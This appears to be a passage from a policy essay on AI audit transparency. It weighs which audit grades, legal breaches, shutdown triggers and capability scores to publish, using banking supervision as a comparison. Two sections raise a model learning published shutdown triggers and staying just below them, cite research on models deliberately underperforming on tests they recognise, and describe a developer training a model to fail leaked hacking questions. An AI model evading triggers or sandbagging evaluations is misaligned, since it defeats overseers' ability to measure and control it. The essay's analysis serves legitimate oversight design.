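If a major model appears every 110 days, though, Pellworth could release three more under the same weak control in the year before the public heard about it. The regulator would know, but SVB's supervisors also knew about problems and acted slowly. A rule that ended the delay as soon as Pellworth missed an agreed repair date would put pressure on both the company and the regulator. Anonymous staff surveys, which *Third-party compliance reviews* recommends, could help protect the engineer.

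Publishing an AI company's overall grade is unlikely to start anything like a bank run, so keeping it secret needs a different justification from the one for CAMELS ratings. The best justification is that the grade may be wrong. If auditors' grades have a standard error of 0.7, the difference between two companies' grades has a standard error of about 1, so readers couldn't reliably tell a 2 from a 3. An undeserved good grade could also persuade customers to relax their own precautions. *Third-party compliance reviews* warns that auditors who want to keep a large client may be too generous.

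But outsiders such as Stelling and colleagues already grade developers on what the companies put in writing. If auditors with private access keep their grades secret, the public will rely on people who know less. Pellworth would also have to keep a good grade secret, as Larkmoor must. So the secrecy should be temporary. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and the regulator could start publishing grades once auditors usually agree. Until then, it could adopt Brundage and colleagues' proposal for a standard public summary of each audit's scope, conclusions and level of assurance, since written conclusions can include reservations that a single number leaves out.

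The missing risk summary is the easiest finding to justify publishing, because Pellworth broke a law and US bank supervisors appear to have acted sooner once they had to publish their orders. Auditors make mistakes, so Pellworth should have a short time to correct factual errors before publication. Brundage and colleagues would also include the company's response in the audit record where appropriate. The main danger is that the regulator will concentrate on breaches that are easy to prove. Bank supervisors relied more on published figures after 1989, and an AI regulator might pursue late paperwork while neglecting reckless decisions. Publishing findings about internal controls after a year would let outsiders check whether this was happening.

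Pellworth should publish more of its emergency plan than a bank does. JPMorganChase keeps the triggers in its plan secret to avoid a run, but Pellworth would not cause a run by announcing that it will shut the model down when, for example, the model copies itself to an outside server. ARI would make developers publish the thresholds at which they must act. Only the regulator should see technical details that would help a saboteur, including the gaps the auditor found, until Pellworth closes them.

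The model itself might learn the published triggers and stay just short of them. Mehta cites research in which AI models deliberately did worse on tests they recognized, which makes this more plausible. Pellworth could publish what triggers a shutdown and keep secret how it watches for those events. Mehta also notes that in 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier commitments to pause with safety roadmaps and risk reports, which makes a separate emergency plan more useful.

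### Publishing scores without the test questions

An auditor can publish that Pellworth's model broke into 14 of 20 networks without publishing the networks. The Federal Reserve long did something similar with its stress tests, publishing the results while keeping its models mostly secret. The case for keeping the test secret is stronger in AI, because a developer can train a model directly on the questions.

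Leaked questions raise scores on an ordinary test, but a developer might prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities and use the leak to get one. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of 100 hacking problems, and the developer trains it to fail 25 typical ones that have leaked. The model still solves 60 percent of the other 75, or 45 problems, so its score falls to 45 percent although it is just as dangerous.

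Brundage and colleagues recommend that developers promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions without permission. Auditors can also plant distinctive text among the questions to help detect later whether a model has trained on them. In fields such as biosecurity, the questions and answers may be too dangerous to publish.

A secret test can contain errors that nobody outside finds. The auditor could publish its method, the number of questions and the scoring rule before the test begins, and let a second auditor rerun the test from the full record. It could also publish harmless questions after retiring them. Developers could no longer benefit from the answers by then, but they could find mistakes for the auditor to correct in the next test.

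### Who bears the risk and who controls the access

Bank investors accept risk in return for income, and deposit insurance protects most households. A patient whose hospital loses its computers in an AI-assisted attack never agreed to the risk and earned nothing from it. That is a good reason to show the public more than bank investors see. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that helping policymakers and the public understand the risks is arguably the chief task of AI regulation for now. That argument supports publishing capability scores, legal breaches and shutdown triggers promptly, and setting a time limit on most other secrets. It doesn't support publishing a working way around a safeguard, because the same public would suffer the resulting attacks.

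Opponents of forced publication can reply that auditors would lose access. Suppose six developers would accept an audit whose findings stay private for a year, but only two would accept immediate publication. Those two would probably have the least to hide, so the public would learn mainly about the companies it worries about least. METR gave up some control over publication to get better access to GPT-5, though that is only one case.

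The objection is strong while audits are voluntary but weaker if a law requires them, so legislators should make access compulsory before they require the publication of sensitive findings. Until then, developers could all agree to the same publication terms, so that none could seek out an auditor who promised to keep findings secret.

Neither step would guarantee that the engineer talks, and there seems to be no study of how much AI companies' staff tell auditors under different publication rules. An audit firm could run one by telling some employees, chosen at random, that it would publish the findings from their interviews after a month, and telling the others that it would wait a year. It would then keep to both dates and compare how many problems each group raised.
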